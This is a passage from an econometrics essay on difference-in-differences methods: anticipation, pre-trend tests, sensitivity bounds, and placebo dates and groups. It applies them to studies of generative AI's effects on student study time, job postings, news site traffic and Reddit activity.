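- For the effect at the true start, the share of early starters must be the same in every group that switches at a given time, and the average effect must not depend on who started early. Trends must also be parallel among treated units, as well as untreated ones.

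Researchers rarely know whether units started early, so Augustin and colleagues propose a two-step test. The first step compares the groups' trends in periods too long before the recorded start for early starters to matter. If the trends already differ there, the researcher should give up on a difference-in-differences estimate. If they don't, the second step tests the period just before the recorded start. A difference that appears only in that period suggests that some units started early, and the researcher should then use the corrected estimator. The trend test has to come first because the test for early starts also rejects when trends simply differ.

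They try this on Indonesian school exams, using data from Berkhout and colleagues on 38,621 schools from 2010 to 2019. Indonesia introduced computer-based exams to stop widespread cheating, and average scores fell. Schools signed up voluntarily, so they knew about the change in advance, and some seem to have clamped down on cheating a year early so that scores would drop less sharply.

| Year schools switched | Original estimate | Effect at recorded start | Effect at true start | Share starting early |
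|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −5.21 | −4.63 | | |
| 2018 | −7.45 | −7.50 | −7.83 | 16% |
| 2019 | −5.69 | −5.69 | −5.91 | 30% |

Scores run from 0 to 100. The corrected estimates are close to the originals because Berkhout and colleagues had already allowed for one year of anticipation. But parallel trends fail in the earlier periods for the 2017 and 2019 schools, so the two-step rule would have stopped the analysis for two of the three groups.

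### Anticipation

The no-anticipation assumption rules out responses that begin before the treatment date. Economists usually express it by saying that later treatment does not affect earlier outcomes. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that this is trivially true, since causes come before their effects. Researchers are really worried that people respond to the plan for treatment before it begins. In some circumstances, a state had to apply before it could expand Medicaid, and Piccininni and colleagues cite evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion.

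They therefore treat the plan and its implementation as separate causes. Suppose a firm signs a contract in January for an AI system that goes live in June. The firm immediately stops replacing employees who leave, which lowers employment by 1%, and the system lowers it by another 2% in June. With May as the reference period, the estimate is −2%. This is the correct effect of switching the system on, provided the 1% loss would have persisted without it. To get the full −3%, the researcher needs a reference period before January. Anticipation therefore doesn't always bias an estimate, but it does change which effect the estimate measures.

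A common remedy is to leave out the periods around the date. In the twelve-quarter example, a researcher who suspects that quarter 9 is too late a treatment date can drop quarters 7 and 8 and compare quarters 9 to 12 with quarters 1 to 6. This gives −3 for the step and −4.5 for the ramp, both correct for those last four quarters. Dropping only quarter 8 leaves quarter 7 in the baseline and gives a step estimate of −2.57.

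For event studies, *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) describes an equivalent fix. If units may respond up to δ periods early, the researcher moves the reference period back by δ periods, which requires knowing δ. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) notes a similar limit on dropping data, which works only if all the anticipation falls within the dropped periods. When that is uncertain, the paper offers a range for the effect.

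*From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) gets a range for the full effect by assuming that early responses are at most some fraction of it. If the response in the reference period is at most a fifth of the full effect, in either direction, an estimate of −2.4 implies a full effect between −2.4 / 1.2 = −2 and −2.4 / 0.8 = −3.

For AI, the gap might have to be very long. Leaving out the period from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2023 would remove much of the early adoption, but parallel trends would then have to hold across that period too.

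### Study time on ALEKS

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed use of a ramp specification in this literature. It analyses 3.2 million learning interactions from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year, between the third quarter of 2015 and the third quarter of 2025. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

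The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. For each topic and quarter, the study averages the logarithm of the time students spent. It then fits a ramp that starts from ChatGPT's release in the fourth quarter of 2022, with fixed effects for topics and quarters.

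Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters this compounds to 26.9%:

| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

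Time on graph problems stayed stable, so this relative fall is probably close to the absolute fall. The pattern by age also fits an AI explanation, because older students do more of their work unsupervised.

The headline estimate depends on the assumed shape of the effect. When Rismanchian and colleagues fit a step instead of a ramp, the college estimate is −10.0%, because a step gives roughly the average effect over the period and a ramp gives the total effect at its end. The step also fits the data much worse.

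#### Proctored tests

If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should also be quicker under supervision. Rismanchian and colleagues check this with 12.2 million response times from a mathematics placement test for new college students, which some take under supervision (proctoring) and others take alone.

Without proctoring, time on word problems in the placement test fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. With proctoring, the change was almost exactly zero, with a confidence interval from −3.0% to +3.1%. This is good evidence against a general gain in speed, but nobody could run the same check on ordinary study sessions, where the fall was more than twice as large, at 26.9%.

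The same test gives some evidence on learning. The platform usually matches questions to a student's ability, but one in thirty is an extra question assigned at random, so the matching cannot distort comparisons based on these questions. Among them, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems when students were proctored. For a student who used to get 60% right, that would mean about 53%. Without proctoring, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

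A change in the curriculum or the platform would not easily explain the opposite signs. But the proctored result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. When Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, they got a result at least as large 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. They also did not observe AI use, and cannot show that the students who hurried through practice were the ones who later did badly.

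#### The earlier drift

Before ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems was rising relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% per quarter for college students and about 0.5% for high school students. Because this trend ran in the opposite direction to the later fall, Rismanchian and colleagues call their main estimates conservative. Adjusting for it increases the estimated fall from 26.9% to 35.8% for college students and from 31.3% to 37.0% for high school students.

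That adjustment assumes that the drift would have continued in a straight line until 2025. They themselves note that the earlier movements look partly cyclical. If the cycle was due to turn down around 2023, the unadjusted estimates would be too large instead.

#### Four treatment dates

To check that the result does not depend on the exact quarter of ChatGPT's release, Rismanchian and colleagues start the ramp at four different dates. They report the slopes, which grow by about 30% from the earliest date to the latest. The totals below follow from those slopes, taking one quarter off the count for each quarter's delay:

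| Date | College: fall per quarter | College: total by Q3 2025 | High school: fall per quarter | High school: total by Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 2.8% | 26.9% | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Q1 2023 | 3.1% | 26.8% | 3.7% | 31.1% |
| Q2 2023 | 3.4% | 26.4% | 4.0% | 30.4% |
| Q3 2023 | 3.6% | 25.6% | 4.2% | 29.3% |

The total hardly changes, just as in the twelve-quarter example. We can therefore be more confident about the size of the fall by 2025, and an error of a few months in the date would not matter much. But the stable total is very weak evidence of when the fall began. The slope would rise with later treatment dates whether students changed their habits in late 2022 or in late 2023, and Rismanchian and colleagues rightly decline to treat the rise as evidence for their causal explanation.

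All four dates also fall within nine months of one another, between ChatGPT's release and the third quarter of 2023. The exercise therefore cannot show whether a ramp starting in early 2022 would fit just as well. It also doesn't test a later start, which is a real possibility. A curved ramp fits the college and high school data better than the straight one. For college students, the curve shows no fall until about a year after ChatGPT's release, then a fall of about 9% after six quarters and 42% after eleven.

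Rismanchian and colleagues reject this curve because it rises at first, which gradual adoption of AI would not cause, and they suspect that it reflects the earlier drift. They may be right, but the data would also look like this if most students began to rely on AI for mathematics only in 2024, when they had better models or had got used to the tools. Starting the ramp in each quarter from early 2022 to late 2024 and comparing the fits would help to distinguish these explanations.

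## Do similar trends before the date show that the date is right?

Before ChatGPT's release, the time ALEKS students spent on word problems was drifting upwards relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Most researchers hope to find no such pre-trend. They treat near-zero event-study estimates for the periods before the treatment date as evidence of parallel trends, and often as evidence that the date is right.

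Flat estimates before the treatment date are weak evidence that the date is right. In the twelve-quarter example, AI starts to affect the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations in quarter 7. A researcher who uses quarter 5, 6 or 7 as the treatment date gets estimates of zero for every earlier quarter, so she can't use them to tell which of these dates is right. Earlier estimates can show that a date is too late, but only if the data go back far enough. Suppose the gap falls to −3 in quarter 7 and stays there, the chosen date is quarter 9 and the data begin in quarter 7. The gap is −3 in every quarter of the data, so the researcher sees no pre-trend and no effect.

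Flat pre-trends also don't guarantee parallel trends after the date. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) call them neither necessary nor sufficient, and want researchers to explain why the two groups started at different levels and why the cause of that difference wouldn't also affect their trends. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026) show in *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?* that when units choose their own treatment, the value of checking pre-trends depends on how they choose. This matters most for studies that use adoption dates, since firms may adopt AI because they expect to grow.

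### Drifts that the usual test misses

In the usual test, a researcher checks whether the 95% confidence interval of each pre-treatment estimate includes zero. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals and had suitable data for 12 of them. All 12 plotted these intervals, but only one reported a joint test of all the pre-treatment estimates, and none discussed how large a pre-trend the data could rule out.

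That last omission is serious because noisy data alone can make an estimate insignificant. A test's power is its probability of detecting a departure of a given size. Roth used the standard errors from each of the 12 studies to calculate how steep a hypothetical linear drift would have to be for the test to detect it 50% or 80% of the time. Drift here means a difference in trends that has nothing to do with the treatment.

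Even drifts that the test would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the published effect. With those drifts, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect excluded the true value more than half the time in 10 of the 12 studies. In the worst case, a drift that the test would detect only half the time produced a bias larger than the published effect.

The test is weak because it can miss a drift large enough to be mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose the gap drifts by −1 per quarter and AI has no effect. The estimate is then +1 for the quarter before the reference quarter and −1 for the quarter after it. If both estimates have the same standard error, they are equally likely to be statistically significant. So if the test detects this drift half the time, the researcher also has a 50% chance of a false finding in the quarter after the reference quarter, compared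 with 5% for a sound method. The chance is higher in later quarters because the drift reaches −4 by the fourth.

Adding earlier periods helps if the drift is steady, but much less if it accelerates, because the drift is then small before the date and large afterwards. It also helps little when only recent events matter. In Roth's example, a study of COVID-19 cases, parallel trends before 2019 would not be reassuring. Similarly, ten calm years of employment data before 2020 can't show how exposed jobs would have responded to the interest rates of 2022.

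The test can also flag pre-trends that don't exist. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, simulated divorce rates in 48 US states, first with parallel trends and then with a drift. When they checked 14 early estimates one at a time, they found a significant pre-trend in 43% of the samples that had none. Adjusting for the number of estimates cut this to 15%. A resampling method cut it to the intended 5%, but detected the drift only 31% of the time.

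### Reporting only the studies that pass

Reporting only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. In the earlier example, with a drift of −1 per quarter, a study passes only if the test misses an early estimate of +1. This can happen when chance makes the gap in the reference quarter too high. Both estimates are measured relative to that quarter, so the early one moves from +1 towards zero and the later one becomes more negative than −1.

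Roth gives a formula for the average bias among studies that pass:

bias after passing = ordinary bias + (covariance of early and later estimates / variance of early estimate) × (average early estimate among passing studies − true early value)

If the noise is equal and independent in every quarter, the ratio is one half. With a test that catches the drift half the time, the early estimate averages about 0.59 among the studies that pass, so their bias is −1 + 0.5 × (0.59 − 1) = −1.2. Roth proves that, with this kind of noise, the bias is always worse among studies that pass if the drift keeps the same direction. Across the 12 published designs, for a drift caught half the time, passing the test more than doubled the bias in the first period's estimate in one study and reduced it in three.

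Abadie and colleagues nevertheless think the test is usually worth doing, because it also removes some bad studies. Suppose half of all studies have the drift above and the rest have none. Without a test, the average bias is 0.5 in size. With a test that rejects half of the drifting studies and 5% of the sound ones, about 34% of the remaining studies have the drift, and the average bias is 0.34 × 1.2 = 0.41. A simulation in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) also found a partial benefit. With a drift of a tenth of a standard deviation per period and no true effect, 72% of all samples gave a significant result, compared with 25% of those that passed the test, which is still five times the intended rate.

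I think this defence is weaker for studies of AI, because it depends on some studies being sound and others not. Many studies of ChatGPT and employment use the same date and similar exposure scores. If exposed occupations were already drifting in late 2022, most of those studies share the drift, and those that pass the check for similar earlier trends do so mainly by chance.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show in a 2026 working paper that the confidence interval of a study that passed a test of earlier trends remains valid, and is usually wider than necessary, if the conditions that the test checks hold. They also identify cases in which the interval is more reliable after a pass than without a test, even though these conditions fail. But a researcher whose study passed a weak test doesn't know which situation applies.

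In *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026) have the researcher decide in advance how large a departure from parallel trends before the date is acceptable. If the estimated departure is larger, the researcher does not report an estimate of the effect. If it is smaller, the researcher assumes that departures after the date are no more severe than those before it, and widens the interval to allow for them. In large samples, the wider interval is valid among the studies that pass this test.

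They apply this to a Vietnamese reform that abolished some district councils. Two outcomes passed the test, and both intervals included zero. They give no estimate for a third, whether an area had an agricultural extension centre, because the earlier trends differed too much.

### Four explanations for a pre-trend

Suppose a researcher does find a pre-trend. In the twelve-quarter ramp with a treatment date of quarter 9, the gap is 0 up to quarter 6, −1 in quarter 7 and −2 in quarter 8, and it reaches −6 in quarter 12. At least four stories fit these numbers, and they imply very different effects:

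| Explanation | What happened | Effect of AI by quarter 12 | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | AI began to affect jobs in quarter 7 | −6 | Records of AI use in quarters 7 and 8, with larger falls where people used it more |
| Anticipation | Employers cut hiring because they expected AI in quarter 9 | −6, including the early response | An announcement before the fall, and employers who acted on it |
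| Separate earlier shock | Higher interest rates hit exposed jobs from quarter 7 | −4 if that loss stopped growing in quarter 8, 0 if it kept growing | Similar falls in jobs that are sensitive to interest rates but that AI can't do |
| Reversion | Exposed jobs had boomed before quarter 1 and were returning to normal | Between −4 and 0, depending on the normal level | Older data showing that the gap in quarters 1 to 6 was unusual |

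The pre-trend alone cannot separate them. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the change in the gap in any period before the date as a sum:

observed change = departure from parallel trends + change in the anticipation effect

The data show only the sum of anticipation effects and departures from parallel trends. An effect of AI that began before the chosen date counts toward this sum in the same way as anticipation, while a separate shock and reversion are both departures from parallel trends.

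Whether a study allows for anticipation can greatly change its estimate. *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation* (Malani and Reif, 2015) shows this with US reforms of injury lawsuits. In a 2010 working-paper version, allowing for anticipation doubled the estimated effect of the reforms on the number of doctors.

Reversion is the least obvious of the four. The classic case is Ashenfelter's dip, named after an economist who noticed in 1978 that people's earnings fell just before they joined job training programmes. Suppose officials choose workers whose earnings have temporarily dropped by 10 relative to everyone else's, and half of any temporary drop disappears each period. The gap then goes from −10 to −5 to −2.5. If training starts in the third period, the trainees appear to gain 2.5 even if the training has no effect. The same process could run the other way for jobs exposed to AI, which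 could fall back after a boom.

A long series can help with reversion, because reversion slows as the gap approaches its normal level. An announcement date can help with anticipation. Fenaroli judges how strongly people responded early by using the two years between the announcement and the start of Medicare Part D, which covers prescription drugs for older Americans. The result fits earlier evidence that some patients delayed buying medicines until the cover began.

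Of the four explanations, anticipation is the easiest to rule out for ChatGPT, since even OpenAI's staff underestimated how popular it would be. Anticipation is more plausible for later models, which employers were expecting. A wrong date is plausible for programmers, who had Copilot in 2021, but much less plausible for most other office workers. For those other workers, the main alternatives are an earlier shock and reversion, and the pandemic-era pre-trend in exposed jobs could reflect both.

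### How large could the bias be?

Instead of asking whether the pre-trend is zero, a researcher can ask how bad later departures would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turn this into bounds. Let δₜ be the difference in trends between the two groups, from the reference period (period 0) to period t, that would exist without the treatment. Their relative-magnitudes assumption is:

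|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × max |δₛ₊₁ − δₛ|, for every t ≥ 0, with the maximum over all s < 0

The right-hand side is the largest departure from one period to the next before the date, multiplied by M̄, a number the researcher chooses. With M̄ = 1, later departures can be at most as large as the largest earlier one. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the date as after it.

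Suppose the largest quarterly departure before the date was 0.5 and M̄ is 1. In the worst case, the gap departs by 0.5 in the same direction every quarter, so the fourth-quarter estimate may be off by 4 × 0.5 = 2 either way. An estimate of −3 becomes a range from −5 to −1, which still supports the conclusion that employment fell. An estimate of −1.5 becomes a range from −3.5 to +0.5, which includes zero and so no longer supports that conclusion. The researcher can also report the value of M̄ at which the conclusion fails, which is 3 / 2 = 1.5 for the estimate of −3.

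These ranges ignore sampling error, which matters because early estimates are often noisy. Rambachan and Roth's confidence sets account for it. A researcher could narrow the bounds by leaving out a turbulent year, since adding earlier quarters can raise the largest departure but can't lower it.

On ALEKS, the average drift before ChatGPT's release was about a quarter as steep as college students' later fall, and in the opposite direction. Later departures would have to be about four times as large as that drift to explain the fall. But the bounds depend on the largest quarterly departure before the release, which was probably larger than the average.

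Gradual adoption is a difficult case for this method because the bounds widen over the same quarters in which the effect builds. With a largest departure of 0.5 and M̄ = 1:

| Quarters after the date | Possible bias | Step of −3 | Ramp of −1 per quarter | Ramp of −0.4 per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | −3.5 to −2.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
| 4 | ±2 | −5 to −1 | −6 to −2 | −3.6 to +0.4 |
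| 8 | ±4 | −7 to +1 | −12 to −4 | −7.2 to +0.8 |

The step is convincing evidence at first but is inconclusive after two years. The slow ramp never becomes convincing, because the possible bias grows more each quarter than the effect does.

An early treatment date doesn't bias the event-study estimates, but it does widen the bounds on later effects. If AI began to affect an occupation only in late 2025, a study with a November 2022 date would already have bounds of about ±6 when the effect started.

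The explanation for the pre-trend also affects the bounds. Suppose the data include only one quarterly change in the gap before the date, which is −1, and the estimate for the first quarter after the date is −3. If the −1 was a departure from parallel trends and M̄ is 1, the effect lies between −4 and −2. If the −1 was entirely due to anticipation, Fenaroli's method gives exactly −4, because there is no departure from parallel trends to project forwards.

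### Subtracting the trend

Many researchers who find a pre-trend fit a straight line to the estimates from before the date, extend it and subtract it from the later estimates. Others add a separate linear trend for each group to the regression and estimate those trends from the whole period, including the time after the date. Either method can remove a real effect.

If the treatment date in the ramp example is quarter 9 and the data start in quarter 7, the gap is −1 and then −2 before the date, so the line predicts −3, −4, −5 and −6 for quarters 9 to 12. The actual values are the same, so the estimated effect is zero.

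Using the right date doesn't solve this if the regression estimates the trend from all twelve quarters. The gap is flat before quarter 7 and falls by 1 per quarter from then on, so the regression estimates a common trend of −0.5 per quarter. The average gap is 3.5 lower in the second half than in the first, and the midpoints of the two halves are six quarters apart. The trend accounts for 6 × 0.5 = 3 of this drop, leaving an estimated effect of −0.5.

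Subtracting a trend can also produce a false effect. Suppose a hiring boom raised employment in exposed jobs by 0.5 per quarter relative to other jobs, then ended just as a new model came out, and the model had no effect. The earlier trend, extended four quarters, predicts a further gain of 2. The actual gain is zero, so the researcher reports that AI reduced employment by 2. Reversion causes the same error, because it slows down while the extended trend continues at the same rate.

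The method is most defensible when the drift has a known, slow cause, such as a long-run change in the supply of workers, and its slope was steady for years. The researcher should fit the line only to periods before AI could have had any effect. A sudden jump at the treatment date also helps, because, as Abadie and colleagues point out, without a break at that date nobody can tell a drift from a slowly rising effect that people anticipated. Gradual adoption usually produces no such jump.

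Rambachan and Roth offer a less rigid version, in which the slope of the drift can change by at most M from one period to the next. The extrapolation can then be off by up to M × h(h + 1) / 2 after h periods. If the slope can change by 0.1 per quarter, the error can reach 1 after four quarters, 3.6 after eight and 7.8 after twelve. A trend from before ChatGPT's release may therefore be a reasonable guide to 2023, but it is a poor one to late 2025.

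## What can placebo dates and searches for breaks establish?

Researchers can also check a study by repeating it at placebo dates, which are false treatment dates at which a sound method should find no effect. If the method often finds large effects at such dates, a large estimate at the real date is weak evidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the periods before AI could have had any effect. For most office jobs these run up to November 2022, and for programmers only up to Copilot's preview in June 2021.
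2. Choose how much time to compare on either side of a date, such as four quarters before and four after. List every date for which both stretches fit inside the periods kept.
3. Treat each of these dates in turn as the treatment date and repeat the estimate, with the same groups, outcome and regression.
4. Estimate the effect at the real date in the same way, and rank it among the placebo estimates.

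The rank gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of placebo estimates at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of placebo dates)

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real date is one of the dates being ranked. If nothing special happened on that date, its estimate was equally likely to take any rank.

Suppose a researcher has quarterly data for 2015 to 2019. If each placebo date needs four quarters of data on either side, the 20 quarters allow 13 placebo dates. If one of the 13 placebo estimates is at least as large as the estimate for the real date, p = 2/14 = 0.14. Even if none is, p = 1/14 = 0.07, so this test can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

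A low p-value means the gap between the groups moved unusually at the real date, whatever the reason. Neither placebo dates nor pre-trends from calm years can rule out 2022 interest rates as the cause.

### Overlapping windows and slow effects

Monthly data provide many more placebo dates, but estimates for dates a month apart use almost the same data. Sixty months, with twelve on either side of each date, leave 37 placebo dates and a lowest possible p-value of 1/38 = 0.026. If the noise is independent from month to month, the correlation between estimates k months apart, each using h months on either side, is 1 − 3k/(2h) for k up to h. For neighbouring months and h = 12, that is 0.875. It is usually higher in practice, because a good month for employment tends to follow another good month. Only two 24-month windows fit into five years without overlapping, so the 37 estimates provide much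 less evidence than 37 independent tests would, and the p-value of 0.026 is much too low.

False dates near the true start cause a different problem, because their estimates include part of the real effect. The table returns to the twelve-quarter example, in which AI starts to affect the gap in quarter 7, and compares three quarters on either side of each date:

| Date tried (quarter) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (true) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
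|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Ramp of −1 per quarter | 0 | −0.33 | −1 | −2 | −2.67 | −3 | −3 |

Only quarter 4 is a clean placebo date. Quarters 5 and 6 come before the true start, but their "after" periods run past it. When the effect is a step, the true date still has the largest estimate. When the effect is a ramp, the true date ranks fourth of seven, which gives p = 4/7 = 0.57 even though the data contain a real effect and no noise.

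A slow effect may be hard to distinguish from noise, even with clean placebo dates. Suppose AI lowers the gap by a further 0.4 each quarter, and noise alone produces placebo estimates of up to 1.5 in either direction. The average effect over four quarters is −1.0, which is within the placebo range. Over eight quarters it is −1.8, which is outside that range. But five years of data have room for only five placebo dates with eight quarters on either side, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

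All these problems affect a test of the AI milestones of 2022. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) looked for a change in the relationship between AI patents and public interest in AI. It used monthly counts of US patent documents on AI and an index of Google searches for 20 AI-related terms, neither of which measures harm.

For each month of 2022 they took the 12 months before it and the 12 months after. They then scored how much better two separate models, one for each half, predicted the data than a single model of all 24 months. Four of the months contained a milestone, and the other eight served as placebos. A placebo month, February, came first with a score of 0.36. ChatGPT's month came 11th of 12. The p-values below come from applying the formula above to their scores:

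| Milestone | Month in 2022 | Score | p-value against the eight placebo months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | April | 0.13 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| White House AI Bill of Rights | October | −1.66 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion (an image generator) | August | −3.13 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| ChatGPT | November | −3.71 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

(Rafe and Das write that no milestone ranked in the top three, but their own table puts DALL·E 2 second.)

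They correctly conclude that the milestones do not stand out from the placebo months, but the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With eight placebos, even a milestone that ranked first would have had a p-value of 1/9 = 0.11. Windows for neighbouring months share 23 of their 24 months. Every window also includes December 2022, the first full month after ChatGPT's release, so no placebo is free of ChatGPT's possible effects. December is itself a placebo month, although it is arguably the right treatment month for a product released on 30 November. The US patent office usually publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so most of those it published in 2023 were filed before ChatGPT's release. The result is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing.

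### Placebo groups and placebo outcomes

Economists also use the word "placebo" for two checks that leave the date alone:

| Check | What the researcher falsifies | What a large false effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo date | When treatment began | The gap between these groups often moves this much |
| Placebo group | Who was treated | Groups often diverged this much at that time |
| Placebo outcome | What treatment changed | Something other than AI affected the treated group |

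Nee and colleagues used the other subject archives as placebo groups, treating each as if it were mathematics. The supervised ALEKS placement test was much like a placebo outcome, because students could not easily use AI on it.

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), a World Bank study, uses placebo groups on a larger scale, analysing 285 million US job postings from 2018 to mid-2025. Among jobs with similar exposure to generative AI, it compares occupations where AI is more likely to replace workers with those where it is less likely to. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the others. The fall was 6% in the first year and 18% in the third.

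Liu and colleagues then ran 400 placebo tests. In each one, they randomly assigned half of all occupations to the treated group and repeated the estimate with the date unchanged. The real first-year estimate was at the 6.5th percentile of the placebo estimates, the second-year estimate was at the 0.25th, and the third-year estimate was lower than all of them. So the first-year fall is not especially unusual, but a random split would almost never produce falls as large as the later ones.

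This is good evidence that the two groups of occupations diverged. It doesn't show when they diverged, because all 400 tests use the same date. It also doesn't show that AI was the reason. Two random halves contain about as many remote jobs, or jobs sensitive to interest rates, as each other, but groups split by AI score may not. Any trait that goes with the score and mattered after 2022 could therefore push the real estimate outside the random range.

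In another check, which bears more directly on the date, Liu and colleagues drop the control for generative AI exposure or replace it with an older index of AI exposure. Postings in the replaceable occupations then seem to start falling before ChatGPT's release. They conclude that the original control is essential. That may be right, but the apparent start of the fall still depends on which exposure index they use.

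Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, give an example of how the effect of an occupation's suitability for remote work can be mistaken for an effect of AI. They use 368 million postings from 2016 to 2025, from the same data company. In exposed occupations, postings for junior jobs fell considerably more than postings for senior jobs after ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make ChatGPT look responsible. But the gap opened in 2021–22 and showed no break at the release, and it disappears after controlling for how suited each occupation already was to remote work. They also find that total postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to less exposed ones, and they consider that fall causal.

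### Randomised start dates

When units start treatment at different times, a researcher can assign each one a random false start date. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) does this for news websites that blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A site blocks a crawler by naming it in a public file called robots.txt, and archived copies of the file show roughly when each site first did so. Of the 30 large news sites in the main sample, 24 eventually blocked at least one AI crawler.

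Zhao and Berman compare these sites with sites that had not yet blocked or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Three separate sources of traffic data give similar estimates (−0.074, −0.069 and −0.065 in logarithms), but only the first estimate's 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

They then randomised the adoption weeks in three ways, with 50 draws each:

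| Sites given a false week | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that later blocked | Sites that never blocked | No draw as negative as the real estimate |
| Sites that never blocked | Other sites that never blocked | Noisy, some estimates negative, none significant |
| Sites that never blocked | The same, plus later blockers up to the week they blocked | No draw as negative as the real estimate |

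For the first and third versions, the one-sided p-value is 1/51 = 0.02, the lowest possible with 50 draws. The second version provides little evidence because only six of the 30 sites never blocked.

The tests make it unlikely that the method itself produces a 7% fall from staggered dates. They are less useful for ruling out that publishers blocked crawlers just when they expected to lose readers, because the false weeks are random and don't reproduce any link between the real weeks and a publisher's reasons for blocking. Zhao and Berman check for this separately and find that a site's recent traffic growth does not predict when it blocks. They also find that 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in the file around that time, and the other five made only minor changes.

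Another weakness of the first version is that it draws false weeks evenly from all the weeks before a site blocked, whereas real blocking was concentrated in mid-to-late 2023. If something else reduced the blocking sites' traffic in those months, few of the false weeks would coincide with the drop. It would be better to draw the false weeks from the actual distribution of blocking weeks, as Zhao and Berman suggest for the second version.

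Visits are a reasonable measure of harm to publishers, which depend on readers for their income. But the treatment is the publisher's own decision to block, so the 7% drop in visits is harm from a defence against AI. The drop may also be temporary, since the estimates stay negative but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

### Rival events as placebo dates

Researchers can also test the dates of other events that might explain the result. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studies Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. Google's rules prevent the summaries from citing adult content, so the paper compares 70,683 general communities on Reddit, a discussion site, with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025.

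Google released AI Overviews to all US users on 14 May 2024 and extended them to six more countries on 15 August. Zhang and colleagues use August as their main treatment date and May as an alternative:

| Treatment date | Comments per community per day | People commenting per community per day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | +10.7 (10.1%) | +5.6 (10.5%) |
| 15 August 2024 | +12.6 (12.0%) | +6.7 (12.4%) |

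The conclusion is the same with either date. As on ALEKS, where later start dates gave steeper slopes, the larger August estimate does not by itself show that August is the right date. But the two estimates can be combined to work out when the rise happened. Let b be the average gap between the groups from 14 May to 14 August, and c the average gap from 15 August on, both relative to the months before May. These periods lasted 93 and 351 days, and the period before May lasted 134, so:

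- May date: (93b + 351c) / 444 = 10.68
- August date: c − 93b / 227 = 12.62

The solution is b ≈ 1.3 and c ≈ 13.2. Ignoring sampling error, nearly all of the rise came after the August expansion. A steady ramp from 14 May with the same b would have given c ≈ 7.6. This supports August as the more important date, although something else could have happened in the autumn of 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three events from early 2024 as false treatment dates, with 30 days on either side:

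| Event | Comments per day | p-value | People commenting per day | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit licenses its content to Google, 22 February | −0.14 | 0.89 | −0.34 | 0.31 |
| Google updates its search ranking, 5 March | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Reddit lists on the stock market, 21 March | −0.13 | 0.90 | −0.78 | 0.003 |

The standard errors for comments are about 1, so a sudden jump of more than two or three comments a day would probably have shown up, and none did. The one significant result is in the opposite direction to the main finding.

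These tests are useful for detecting a sudden effect of the rival events, but much less useful for detecting a slow one. A licensing deal that gradually raised Reddit's visibility could easily have had no measurable effect within 30 days, but the main estimate averages over almost a year. The three tests also overlap, with each pair of windows sharing more than half its days. A significant estimate would have been hard to interpret because a real event happened on each date. It could have reflected that event or only noise in the gap between the groups.

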